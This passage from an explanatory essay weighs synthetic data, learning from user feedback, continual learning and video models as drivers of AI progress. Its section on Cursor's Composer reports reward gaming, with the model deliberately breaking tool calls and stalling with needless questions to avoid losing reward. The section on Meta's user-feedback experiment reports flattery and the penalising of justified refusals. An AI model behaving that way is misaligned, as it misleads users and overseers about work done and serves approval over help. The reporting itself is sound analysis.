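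Epoch AI was more optimistic in 2024. It acknowledged that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. But it expected developers to overcome the data shortage, through synthetic data or other methods, because they would invest much more in solving it. Several independent studies have since found that rewriting improved general pretraining, which supports some of that optimism.

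Sutton's objection is strongest for knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how a particular factory behaves when a machine starts to fail, because rewriting existing text won't supply it. The objection is much weaker in mathematics and programming, where a checker can verify a solution without observing the world.

### A driver or a way to use compute?

Rewriting existing text produces training data with little compute. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. *BeyondWeb* found little added benefit from using models with more than 3 billion parameters to rewrite text. A model of that size needs roughly 12 billion operations to read one token and write another. Training Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion parameters per token, takes about 192 billion operations per token, so rewriting would add about 6% to the training compute.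 Filtering solutions takes more compute, because at a success rate of 5% the developer discards 19 attempts for each one it keeps.

On current evidence, rewriting is better described as an improvement in pretraining than as a separate driver of AI progress. It may have contributed to the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026, but it can't have caused it alone. *BeyondWeb* lists GPT-5 among the models whose developers had already reported using or benefiting from rephrased text, and OpenAI's loss hardly changed until after GPT-5.2.

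Synthetic data that passes a reliable checker has more room to grow, because developers can keep producing it as long as they have compute and suitable problems. But progress from this data, like progress from RL, would depend on having a model that occasionally succeeds and a grader that can detect when it does.

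## Can models improve from the experience they gather in use?

Synthetic data and RL environments both depend on graders that developers have to build. Users could do some of the grading for free. They bring real tasks and accept, correct or abandon the model's output, so a developer that records these reactions can use them as rewards, and gets more of them as its business grows.

### The argument for an "Era of Experience"

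The best-known argument for learning from experience is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). David Silver led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is the critic who calls synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that human data contains only what people already know, and that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the data that can still improve a strong model. The model will also outgrow any fixed method of making synthetic data. An agent that learns by acting and observing the results avoids this problem, because as it improves, it reaches new situations that give it more advanced data.

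Their main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated 100 million more using a program that checks proofs. It then became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that progress from human data alone was clearly slowing, and OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat at the time. But the loss fell sharply in 2026, and most models that year probably didn't exhaust the supply of text. Their premise holds up better for knowledge that nobody has written down.

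The claim that data grows with skill is true of AlphaProof because there are always harder statements to prove and the checker can judge any proof. A deployed assistant, however, gets only the tasks users give it. Users may give a model harder work as they come to trust it, but this isn't guaranteed. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that stronger models stop learning anything new from existing tasks, but Cursor addressed this by having engineers and large groups of AI agents build harder environments.

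Silver and Sutton also want "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. For example, a model would learn whether a cake recipe is good from people who ate the cake, rather than from an expert who only read the recipe. A model that learns only from the expert can't discover a recipe that the expert would wrongly reject. This argument is convincing, but consequences can take a long time to appear, and Silver and Sutton note that nobody can complete a drug trial overnight.

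Users also have different goals, so Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that chooses a reward to suit each one. For someone who wants to get fitter, it could base the reward on heart rate, sleep and step count. The network would adjust its choices over time according to how satisfied users were. The reward would then ultimately depend on human judgement again, so the agent could still learn to please people without helping them.

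### How Cursor trains on its users

The company behind the code editor Cursor has published the most detailed account of a working system. SpaceX bought the company in 2026, and the product became Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

The simpler of its two systems trains Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

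0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. A model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on any further edits it could lead to.

Cursor then adjusts the weights, θ, using the policy gradient:

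∇J(θ) = E[r(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s)]

J is the average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, r is the reward, and π is the probability that the model takes that action. E is the average over actions taken by the current model. After an update, the existing data comes from the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh data, which it calls "on-policy" data. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

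The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 25, so rejections would fall from 75 to 54. Tab mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which makes it a better product but doesn't show that it can write code it couldn't write before.

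Cursor's other system trains Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours, which Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates all the weights. It then tests the new version, including on its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse.

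In a randomized comparison among users, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response delay fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many cycles this took, so the figures don't show the rate of progress.

Effects this small are hard to detect. If users had kept 70% of edits before, a 2.28% relative increase would bring the share to 71.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, Cursor would need about 13,000 edits from each version. A popular product can easily collect that many, but a new one would have difficulty.

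Composer also learned to game the reward. Cursor at first discarded attempts in which the model called a tool incorrectly. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and the model fails at a certain kind of task 80% of the time. An attempt with a valid tool call is worth −0.6 on average and a discarded one is worth 0, so the model does better by breaking the tool call on purpose, which Composer learned to do. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written.

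Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because people who need working code notice when they don't get it. But this applies only to cheating that users can see and that lowers the reward. Cursor caught the unnecessary questions by monitoring how often the model made edits.

### Other ways to learn from use

Meta gave users' reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long trials, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Users' reactions were too noisy to be the main reward, even after heavy filtering, so Meta relied on the preferences of trained annotators. It ended up using only two predictions of user behaviour to help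 select training examples: whether a person would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up.

A company can also use its product to test a new model. Visual Studio Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026) describes training a new Copilot model on suggestions distilled from an older model and filtered by an AI judge. The team then used user satisfaction to help determine whether the new model was better.

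Records of use can serve as ordinary training text too. Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI released in July 2026 soon after the acquisition, trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data showing how programmers and agents work. Training on them this way doesn't require a reward, but the model will also learn the habits of the weaker models in the records unless someone filters those out.

Another approach is to turn real requests into practice tasks. In a July post, Brown (2026), who works on RL for language models, argued that RL directly in production works only in narrow settings and that developers should extract tasks from usage records and build realistic simulations of them. Production RL is probably limited because a user makes each request only once. In an RL environment, the model can attempt the same repair 64 times and learn from the three attempts that succeed. When a user's request fails,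 there is no successful attempt to reinforce. Tab can manage without repeated attempts because it makes hundreds of millions of small, similar predictions, but difficult requests are rarer and more varied.

Cursor seems to have moved in this direction. Its talk at the AI Engineer conference (2026) described an outer loop, in which user feedback and live metrics guide the choice of tests and harder training problems, and an inner loop, in which the model trains on those problems. In this setup, users show the developer what the model should practise, but most of the learning happens in environments built for training.

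### Merging the lessons of many copies

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel describes a more ambitious version, which he credits to the researcher Beren Millidge. Many copies of a model would do different jobs, each learning from its own work. They would then send what they had learned to a central "hive mind", which would distil it into a single model in batches. Every later copy of that model would start with the experience of all the earlier ones, whereas people can pass on experience only slowly, by teaching.

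*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, by Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), describes a method close to this. The method extracts transferable lessons from records of users' interactions, then distils them into the model's weights. Sorting out which lessons transfer is important because a copy working as a consultant might learn both a better way to check a budget and where one client keeps its files, and only the first is useful to everyone. Merging the lessons into the weights also has to leave the model's older skills intact.

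The rarer a situation is, the more use it takes for a model to encounter it. The chance that at least one copy meets a rare situation follows the same formula as pass@k. A thousand copies doing one job each have a 63% chance of meeting something that happens once in a thousand jobs, but only a 0.1% chance of meeting something that happens once in a million. It takes a million copies to raise that to 63%. Each tenfold increase in use therefore adds situations that are about ten times rarer. Dwarkesh Patel expects diminishing returns. He thinks the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, but doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed.

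A company with more users also learns from them sooner. At Tab's 400 million requests a day, an event that occurs once in ten million requests happens 40 times a day. A rival with 1% of the traffic would need 100 days to collect as many examples. That delay matters much more if the lesson soon goes out of date than if it stays useful for years.

### Slow, repetitive and private data

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result. But if Cursor still updated the model every five hours, the model would change 144 times before a month-long project produced a result. The data would be far from on-policy, and it would be hard to tell which of thousands of decisions had mattered.

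Much of the data is also repetitive. People mostly use a model for things it already does well, and if they are satisfied 99% of the time, finding out whether a user was satisfied provides at most 0.08 bits of information on average. Meta removes near-duplicate requests before training and limits any one character to 3% of the conversations. A company can therefore learn much less than the number of tokens it handles would suggest.

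Companies may not be free to use all of the rest. Meta filters conversations for privacy before training on them. The most valuable lessons often come from confidential work, and business customers may object if lessons from theirs end up in a model that their competitors use.

Products that offer several companies' models have a further problem, because their records contain rivals' output. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed cut-off of 12 November. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. The market research firm IDC (2026) points out that the outputs passing through Cursor could have been valuable training data for Grok.

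### When the reward is a happy user

Another Meta experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), tested the effect of rewarding a model for pleasing people. It used the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply, which only about 0.1% of messages receive. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a chatbot, giving this prediction no weight, a little weight or more weight alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety.

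In a live trial, the middle version received 9.7% more hearts than the first, and the most strongly trained version received 28% more. At a base rate of 0.1%, the 28% increase is about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. The model gained them by adopting a more positive, "bubbly" tone throughout, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The strongest version also began ending conversations unnecessarily with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often give a heart when they say goodbye. The reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, since few people like being refused.

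This kind of reward naturally encourages flattery. Someone who asks about a bad business plan will probably enjoy praise more than criticism, and may not learn for months that the praise was wrong. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users, and later said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

Rewards based on later results are harder to earn by flattery. A Spanish tutor could be rewarded for its students' exam results, as Silver and Sutton propose, and a coding agent for edits that stay in the codebase. But these rewards take longer to arrive, and flawed code can stay in the codebase for a long time because nobody has noticed the flaws.

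In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Nathan Lambert compares models that learn from each user to TikTok's feed, which also learns by trial and error what holds a person's attention. He thinks combining a stronger optimiser with more private conversations is dangerous, so he would rather companies did not offer it to the public.

### Does use give the leading companies an advantage?

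A company with many users earns more money, which it can spend on compute, researchers and environments. The companies with the most users would therefore tend to have the best models even if they deleted every conversation.

So far there is little sign that usage data gives a separate advantage. Cursor attributes the gains of Composer 2.5 to more training, more complex RL environments and new learning methods. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) attributes Grok 4.7's gains to a larger base model and a longer RL run on harder tasks. SpaceXAI has access to Cursor's data, but Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% on CursorBench, below Anthropic's Fable 5.1 (51.8%) and above GPT-5.6 Sol (41.7%). This is only weak evidence against an advantage, because Fable 5.1 is much more expensive and Anthropic has many users of its own. Dwarkesh Patel adds that earlier supposed flywheels, including user engagement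 with chatbots, did little to reduce competition between the leading companies.

A developer could test this most directly by training two copies of the same base model with equal compute, one using records of use and the other using only built environments and purchased data. Independent tests on work outside the developer's product would then show whether the first copy was more capable or just better suited to the developer's customers. If the first copy solved problems that the second could not solve even in a thousand attempts, it would have learned something new from use.

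Outsiders can't run that experiment, but they could look for uneven gains. If Cursor's data helps, Grok should have improved most in the programming languages and kinds of task most common among Cursor's users, and should have improved more in those areas than rival models did over the same period. A lasting lead over a company with similar compute but far fewer users would also be good evidence, especially if the lead shrank after that company bought comparable records.

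## Can models keep learning without forgetting?

A developer that collects lessons from how people use its model still has to add them to the model without making it worse at what it already does well. Cursor does this by updating one model for everybody and testing each version before release. Having one copy of a model learn a single customer's work over several months is harder.

### Six months in an accounts department

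Suppose a firm uses an AI assistant to process invoices from January to June. The firm has about 400 rules of its own, such as how many years to spread the cost of a computer over. Most aren't written down, so staff correct the assistant when it breaks one.

One option is to use a long context and keep every earlier invoice and correction in the assistant's prompt. At 200 invoices a day and 500 tokens each, 125 working days would require 12.5 million tokens. Leading models accept about a million, so the prompt would be full within two weeks.

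The assistant could instead keep a notes file and reread it before each invoice. At 100 tokens per rule, the file would take up only 40,000 tokens. But the assistant would have to notice each rule, record it correctly and update it when the firm's policy changes.

With periodic retraining, the assistant keeps making the same mistakes until July, when the developer trains a new model on the old and new data together. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the usual way to add a lot of new data, and reports that it can cost millions of dollars each time for a large language model.

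Continual learning means that the assistant itself improves as the corrections arrive. Let a(j, i) be its accuracy on rule j just after it has learned rule i. A continual learner meets three conditions:

- Learning rule i raises its accuracy on rule i.
- For every earlier rule j, a(j, i) stays close to a(j, j). The same goes for older skills such as arithmetic.
- It learns rule 400 about as easily as rule 1.

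A system that badly fails the second condition suffers from catastrophic forgetting, and one that fails the third has lost plasticity. The definition doesn't specify where the lessons are stored, and researchers disagree about whether notes and a long context are enough or the model's weights have to change.

### Why new training damages old skills

A toy model with two weights shows how forgetting happens. It predicts how many years the firm should spread the cost of a computer over:

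years = w₁ + w₂ × s

Here s is 1 for a second-hand computer and 0 for a new one. In January, the model learned that second-hand computers take two years, ending with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. In March, staff add the fact that new computers take three years, while the model predicts one. The gradient of half the squared error is −2 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, because s is 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step raises w₁ to 2. This improves the prediction for new computers from one year to two, but moves the one for second-hand computers from two years, which was right, to three. After many more steps, w₁ is close to 3 and the model predicts four years for second-hand computers.

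Setting w₁ to 3 and w₂ to −1 would satisfy both rules. Training doesn't find this solution because the March example contains no information about the January rule. Mixing January's examples into the March training would solve the problem, but the developer would have to keep the old data and train on it again with every new rule. A language model has billions of weights, so two rules rarely conflict this directly, but many skills still share the same weights.

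### When a network stops learning

Networks can lose plasticity even when nobody needs their old skills any more. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained image networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks didn't get harder, but the networks got worse at learning them. They classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little better than a linear model, or worse.

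Many units in the networks had gone dormant. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If training makes that input negative for every example, the unit's gradient is also zero, so further training can't easily revive it.

Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

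In this formula, h is the unit's output, and the sum covers the weights that connect it to the next layer. The algorithm periodically replaces the unit with the lowest score. The new unit gets random incoming weights, so it can learn something different, and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't disturb the network at first. A layer of 512 units got about one new unit every 200 updates. In an experiment that gradually added 100 image classes, a network trained the ordinary way ended up 5% less accurate than one retrained from scratch, and continual backpropagation removed this deficit.

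Sutton and Khurram Javed's company, Oak Lab, is trying to build agents that never stop learning. In their interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton said that ideas behind continual backpropagation make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". They aim to build a system with a trillion parameters that keeps learning on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

The published experiments support a much narrower claim. They used small image and robot-control networks, and the network in the 100-class experiment kept training on the old classes, so the experiment didn't test forgetting. In the two-object tasks, weight decay also preserved plasticity, and developers of language models already use it. Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity may not decline at all over a small number of tasks. An assistant with 400 rules to learn would probably start forgetting them long before it lost plasticity.

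### Storing lessons as text

The simplest way to protect old skills is to leave the model's weights unchanged and store lessons as text, but those lessons can still interfere with each other. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested an agent that repaired code over 12 rounds, in which the same families of task recurred. An instruction that helped with one family could hurt performance on another. Storing instructions by family, and retrieving only those for the current one, raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816.

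In 27 further comparisons, the separated memory beat a single shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so the shared memory did slightly worse than no learning.

### Training on self-written notes

Another approach is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the original weights stay fixed. The most common kind, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, W contains 16.8 million numbers and the adapter only 131,072. A firm could have its own adapter, and removing it would restore the original model exactly. But new lessons can still overwrite old ones within the adapter. A separate adapter for each lesson would avoid that, but then the system would have to choose which ones to use.

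Adapters also need suitable training text. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter model short passages to learn, then asked it questions about them without showing the text again. Training on the passages themselves raised accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%.

SEAL trains a model to write better training text for itself. The model reads a passage and writes several "self-edits", such as lists of things the passage implies. The system trains an adapter on each self-edit, tests the adapted model on questions about the passage, and reinforces the self-edit that scored best. After two rounds, accuracy reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% from training on text written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

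The benefit shrank when the model had more to learn. With 200 passages at once, accuracy was 43.8%, and SEAL's lead over self-edits from the untrained model fell from 7.3 points to 2.8. When passages arrived one at a time, accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined. Testing a single self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could easily understand when they were in its prompt, so on this evidence an assistant would do better to look up the firm's manual than to train on it.

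Test-time training uses similar updates to fit the weights to the current problem, then usually discards them once the system has answered. In another of Zweiger and colleagues' experiments, a model with 1 billion parameters solved none of a set of visual puzzles when given examples in its prompt. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts after learning to choose the settings for its own test-time training. There were only eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked ones that test-time training could solve. The method could help the assistant with a difficult invoice, but the assistant would start the next one from its original weights.

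### Nested learning and sleep

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes today's language models as having memory at two extremes. The attention mechanism takes in every new token but keeps nothing once the context ends, while the feedforward layers, which hold much of the model's knowledge, never change after training. The paper compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

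Their alternative design, Hope, has a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates, for example every 1,000 tokens for one block and every 10,000 for the next. The fast block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned, while the slow block retains what it has learned for longer. But if the model keeps learning, old and new information eventually compete for space in the slow block too.

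Google's "sleep" framework, described in *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), adds a step to deal with this. Just before the fast block changes, the system adds a small new adapter to the slower block. It then trains only the adapter until the model behaves as it did before the fast block changed. The older weights stay fixed, so the transfer can't overwrite them. In a second stage, called "dreaming", the model writes practice text for itself, much as SEAL does. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the method to a wider audience in October 2026.

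The most relevant test used two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, that the models had not seen in pretraining. A model that learned them one after the other, only from its context, lost most of its ability to translate them. A version of Hope with three consolidation stages translated almost as well as when it learned each language separately.

The improvement on SEAL's tests was smaller. Sleep scored 46.2% on the 200 passages, compared with 43.2% for SEAL. On the visual puzzles it scored 80% and SEAL scored 72.5%, a difference of three successes in 40 if both methods had five attempts at each of the eight puzzles. The models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, whereas the largest open models have about a trillion. The method also uses new parameters each time it consolidates a lesson, so a system that learned for months would have to keep growing or start reusing old parameters.

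### Do leading models learn from experience?

A strong model can do well on a series of tasks without learning anything from it. To measure learning itself, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system twice, once with its memory of earlier problems and once with a reset before every problem. They define the normalised gain as

g = (r_memory − r_reset) / (r_max − r_reset)

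where each r is an average reward and r_max is the highest average possible. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and earns more reward the fewer queries it uses, out of a budget of 15. Suppose it needs 12 queries per question when it starts fresh each time, and six when it remembers the database's layout. Its reward rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and if the maximum is 1, the normalised gain is 0.4/0.8, or 50%.

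The other five tasks include fixing a series of bugs in one codebase, forecasting sales, and playing poker against an opponent with a weakness. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, gained 25.4%. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, gained 19.5%, although the margins of error overlap.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. The results for GPT-5.4 support this only in part. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, the live leaderboard, had somewhat different figures in late November:

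| Memory used with GPT-5.4 | Gain, June paper | Gain, November leaderboard | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Mem0 (retrieves relevant facts) | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Codex (compresses a long history) | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| Notepad (the model edits its own notes) | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |
| ACE (maintains a playbook) | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |

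Mem0 matched or beat the full history on gain, but its total reward was lower. The short sequences also favour keeping the full history: each has only 12 to 120 problems, whereas the accounting assistant would process 25,000 invoices in six months.

The tables change halfway through the database task, and agents often struggled to give up early beliefs that feedback had shown to be wrong. Asawa and colleagues measured gain on the first problem after each such change, when only older knowledge can help. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on these problems, so nearly all its learning was specific to the latest situation. In a task about medical studies, spurious correlations misled the agents and no system learned much.

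Results also depend on how the tasks relate to each other. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks in which later tasks reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, and compared them with ordinary sequences that don't guarantee any overlap. Memory systems differed clearly in how well they picked up new lessons on the controlled sequences, but hardly differed on the ordinary ones. On ordinary sequences and on tasks held back from learning, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents perform worse.

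In late November, the leaderboard for Continual Learning Bench still listed only models from spring 2026 or earlier. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has newer results. It tests agents on an obscure board game with 21 objectives. An agent plays ten games, taking notes, and its score is the better of the last two. To measure the gain from practice, Epoch AI subtracts the agent's score when it plays only two games with no practice. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three.

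An outside audit of the July version found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI has since seen more capable models take better notes and learn more from them. But extending a run from 10 games to 18 made little difference, so practice seems to stop helping fairly soon.

### Is continual learning the missing piece?

Dwarkesh Patel sees the lack of on-the-job learning as a major reason to doubt that AGI is close, and Sutton and Javed argue that the world is too complex for any fixed model to be adequate. The best argument for changing the weights is that people can't write down everything they learn. An accountant who has processed 25,000 invoices may notice that one looks wrong before being able to explain why, but a notes file contains only what the assistant could put into words. Notes also add to the cost of every task. Rereading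 40,000 tokens of notes for each of 200 invoices a day adds up to 8 million tokens daily, although storing the processed text between requests can make this much cheaper.

The opposing view is that long contexts, notes and frequent new models will be enough. Most of what is special about a firm might fit in a few hundred explicit rules, while the general skill of judging invoices comes with the next release. Models improved at Epoch AI's board game while their weights stayed fixed, which supports this view. AI progress since 2024 has also come overwhelmingly from models that don't change between releases, so continual learning wasn't necessary for that progress, though it might have made it faster.

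Neither side has a direct comparison using frontier models. The evidence for changing the weights comes mostly from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, while Continual Learning Bench and *AGENTCL* have so far tested only systems that store lessons outside the weights. Newer benchmarks also focus on learning outside the weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) freezes the weights and lets agents carry other information from task to task. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), agents collect written skills over 100 subtasks. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) measures whether experience helps agents across a series of machine-learning experiments. A direct comparison is hard to run because small models would do badly on most of these tasks whether or not they learned, and outsiders can't retrain the closed models that do well.

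A developer could settle much of this by giving two copies of a large model the same six months of work and equal compute. One copy would rely on its context and notes, while the other would also update its weights. If the second began to outperform the first once the history no longer fit in the context, and kept its older skills, continual learning would look like a driver of progress. Customers refusing to switch to a stronger new model because their existing one had learned their work would also suggest this.

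The opposing view would have more support if new models with fixed weights achieved most of the remaining three quarters of the possible gain on Continual Learning Bench, especially on the first problem after a change. It would have stronger support if assistants with six months of notes did as well as employees with six months of experience. The benchmark result would be cheap to check, since a full run with the spring models cost between $8 and $63.

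## Could video, world models and robotics data open a new source of scaling?

An AI assistant that kept learning on the job would still learn only from what passes through a computer. Some researchers think AI also needs to learn from video and physical experience. Their case combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- Video is a huge store of training data that developers have barely used.
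- A world model, which predicts how an environment will change, can serve as a simulator in which agents practise.
- Robots will gather information about the physical world that no text contains.

Even if all three are true, the result might only be AI that sees better and is more useful for physical work. To drive AI progress more broadly, video or robot data would also have to improve reasoning, programming or research.

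### How many tokens of video are there?

Nvidia trained its video-generation model, Cosmos, on 20 million hours of video. The totals below assume developers could use a billion hours, 50 times as much. This is a round number, and the totals are proportional to it.

The number of tokens in an hour of video depends on how a model divides it up. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model of the same name that cuts video into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, each two frames deep. At a resolution of 256 by 256 pixels, each pair of frames becomes 256 tokens, so the model receives 512 tokens a second at four frames a second. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, which uses 256 tokens per frame at 20 frames a second, or 5,120 tokens a second. A transcript of someone speaking 150 words a minute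 has about 3.3 tokens a second.

| Method | Tokens per second | Tokens in a billion hours | Compared with 300 trillion tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript of constant speech | 3.3 | 12 trillion | 0.04 times |
| V-JEPA 2 | 512 | 1,840 trillion | 6 times |
| Dreamer 4 | 5,120 | 18,400 trillion | 61 times |

So the same billion hours could contain a small fraction of the tokens in Epoch AI's estimate of the usable public text, or many times that estimate. The higher totals are misleading, though, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. Sampling ten times as many frames from a video produces ten times as many tokens but much less than ten times as much information.

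The returns from more video also look modest so far. When Assran and colleagues increased their training set from 2 million videos to 22 million, a small model's average score on six tests of recognising objects and actions rose by 1.0 point. In a separate comparison, selecting more suitable scenes from YouTube raised the average by 1.4 points. Larger models gained more from the full dataset, so the benefit of more video may be greater than the small model's results suggest.

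Developers would run out of compute before they ran out of video. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would need about 10^27 operations to train once on the 1,840 trillion tokens, roughly ten times the limit that most Claude models released in 2026 stayed under. The supply of text probably didn't limit most of those models, so more tokens are not a strong reason to use video unless they teach a model something that text doesn't.

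### Two ways to predict what happens next

One way to build a world model is to have it generate images. Google DeepMind's Veo turns a prompt into a video clip, and its Genie 3 creates a scene that a user or an agent can move around in.

Many such models learn by removing noise. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and the training program mixes it equally with random noise of 0.2, giving 0.5. The network learns to predict 0.6, the difference between the clean value and the noise. Because the mixture is halfway between the two, adding half of that difference, 0.3, restores the original 0.8. To create a new frame, the model starts from pure noise and repeats such steps, guided by earlier frames and the user's action.

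V-JEPA 2 predicts an abstract description instead of a picture. An encoder turns each block of video into a list of numbers, called its representation. Training hides some blocks and minimises

L = ‖P(E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the visible part of the video, y is the hidden part, E is the encoder, P is a network that predicts the missing representations, and the bars mean the sum of absolute differences. An encoder that gave every block the same representation would score perfectly without learning anything. To prevent this, the targets come from Ē, a slowly changing average of earlier versions of the encoder, and training doesn't directly adjust Ē to reduce the loss.

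The argument for this design is that much of a video is unpredictable and unimportant. If fluttering leaves cover 5,000 pixels of a picture and a rolling ball covers 50, and a model is equally wrong about each pixel, the ball accounts for about 1% of the error. A model that has to reproduce pixels will therefore use much of its capacity on the leaves. V-JEPA 2's representations can omit the leaves and keep the ball, but they may also omit a detail that a robot later needs.

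### What can a video model do without extra training?

The best-known evidence that video models acquire general visual skills comes from Google DeepMind, which makes and sells Veo. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Veo 3 on 62 varied tasks it had no specific training for, using pictures and written instructions, and measured its performance on seven tasks more carefully. The study analysed 18,384 videos.

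In one task, Veo had to slide a red circle through a maze to a green circle without crossing a wall. Given ten attempts at each 5×5 maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes at least once, compared with 14% for Veo 2. If every maze were equally hard, Veo 3's result would correspond to a 14% chance of success per attempt. Models built for a single task were still better at that task. For example, Veo 3's best of ten attempts at finding the edges of objects scored 0.77, while the best specialised model scored 0.90.

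Success also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Veo was asked to complete symmetrical patterns, its success rate on random patterns differed by 64 percentage points between the best and worst prompts. A language model rewrites prompts before they reach Veo, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this model, rather than Veo, probably solved some of the puzzles, such as Sudokus. They checked that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone.

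When Gemini received the mazes as text, however, it beat Veo 3 on small ones and fell behind only on 9×9 mazes. Generating video therefore seems useful for solving some spatial problems, but the experiment doesn't show whether training on video would make a language model better at reasoning about anything else.

### Planning a robot's movements

A video on the web shows what happened but not which commands would make a robot do the same. To link video to actions, Assran and colleagues kept V-JEPA 2's encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video paired with records of the gripper's movements. The predictor uses the current picture and a possible action to predict the representation of the next picture.

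The robot then gets a photograph of the goal. It predicts the outcomes of 800 random actions, keeps the actions whose predicted outcomes are closest to the photograph's representation, and samples new actions near them. After ten rounds, it carries out the best action, takes a new picture and plans again.

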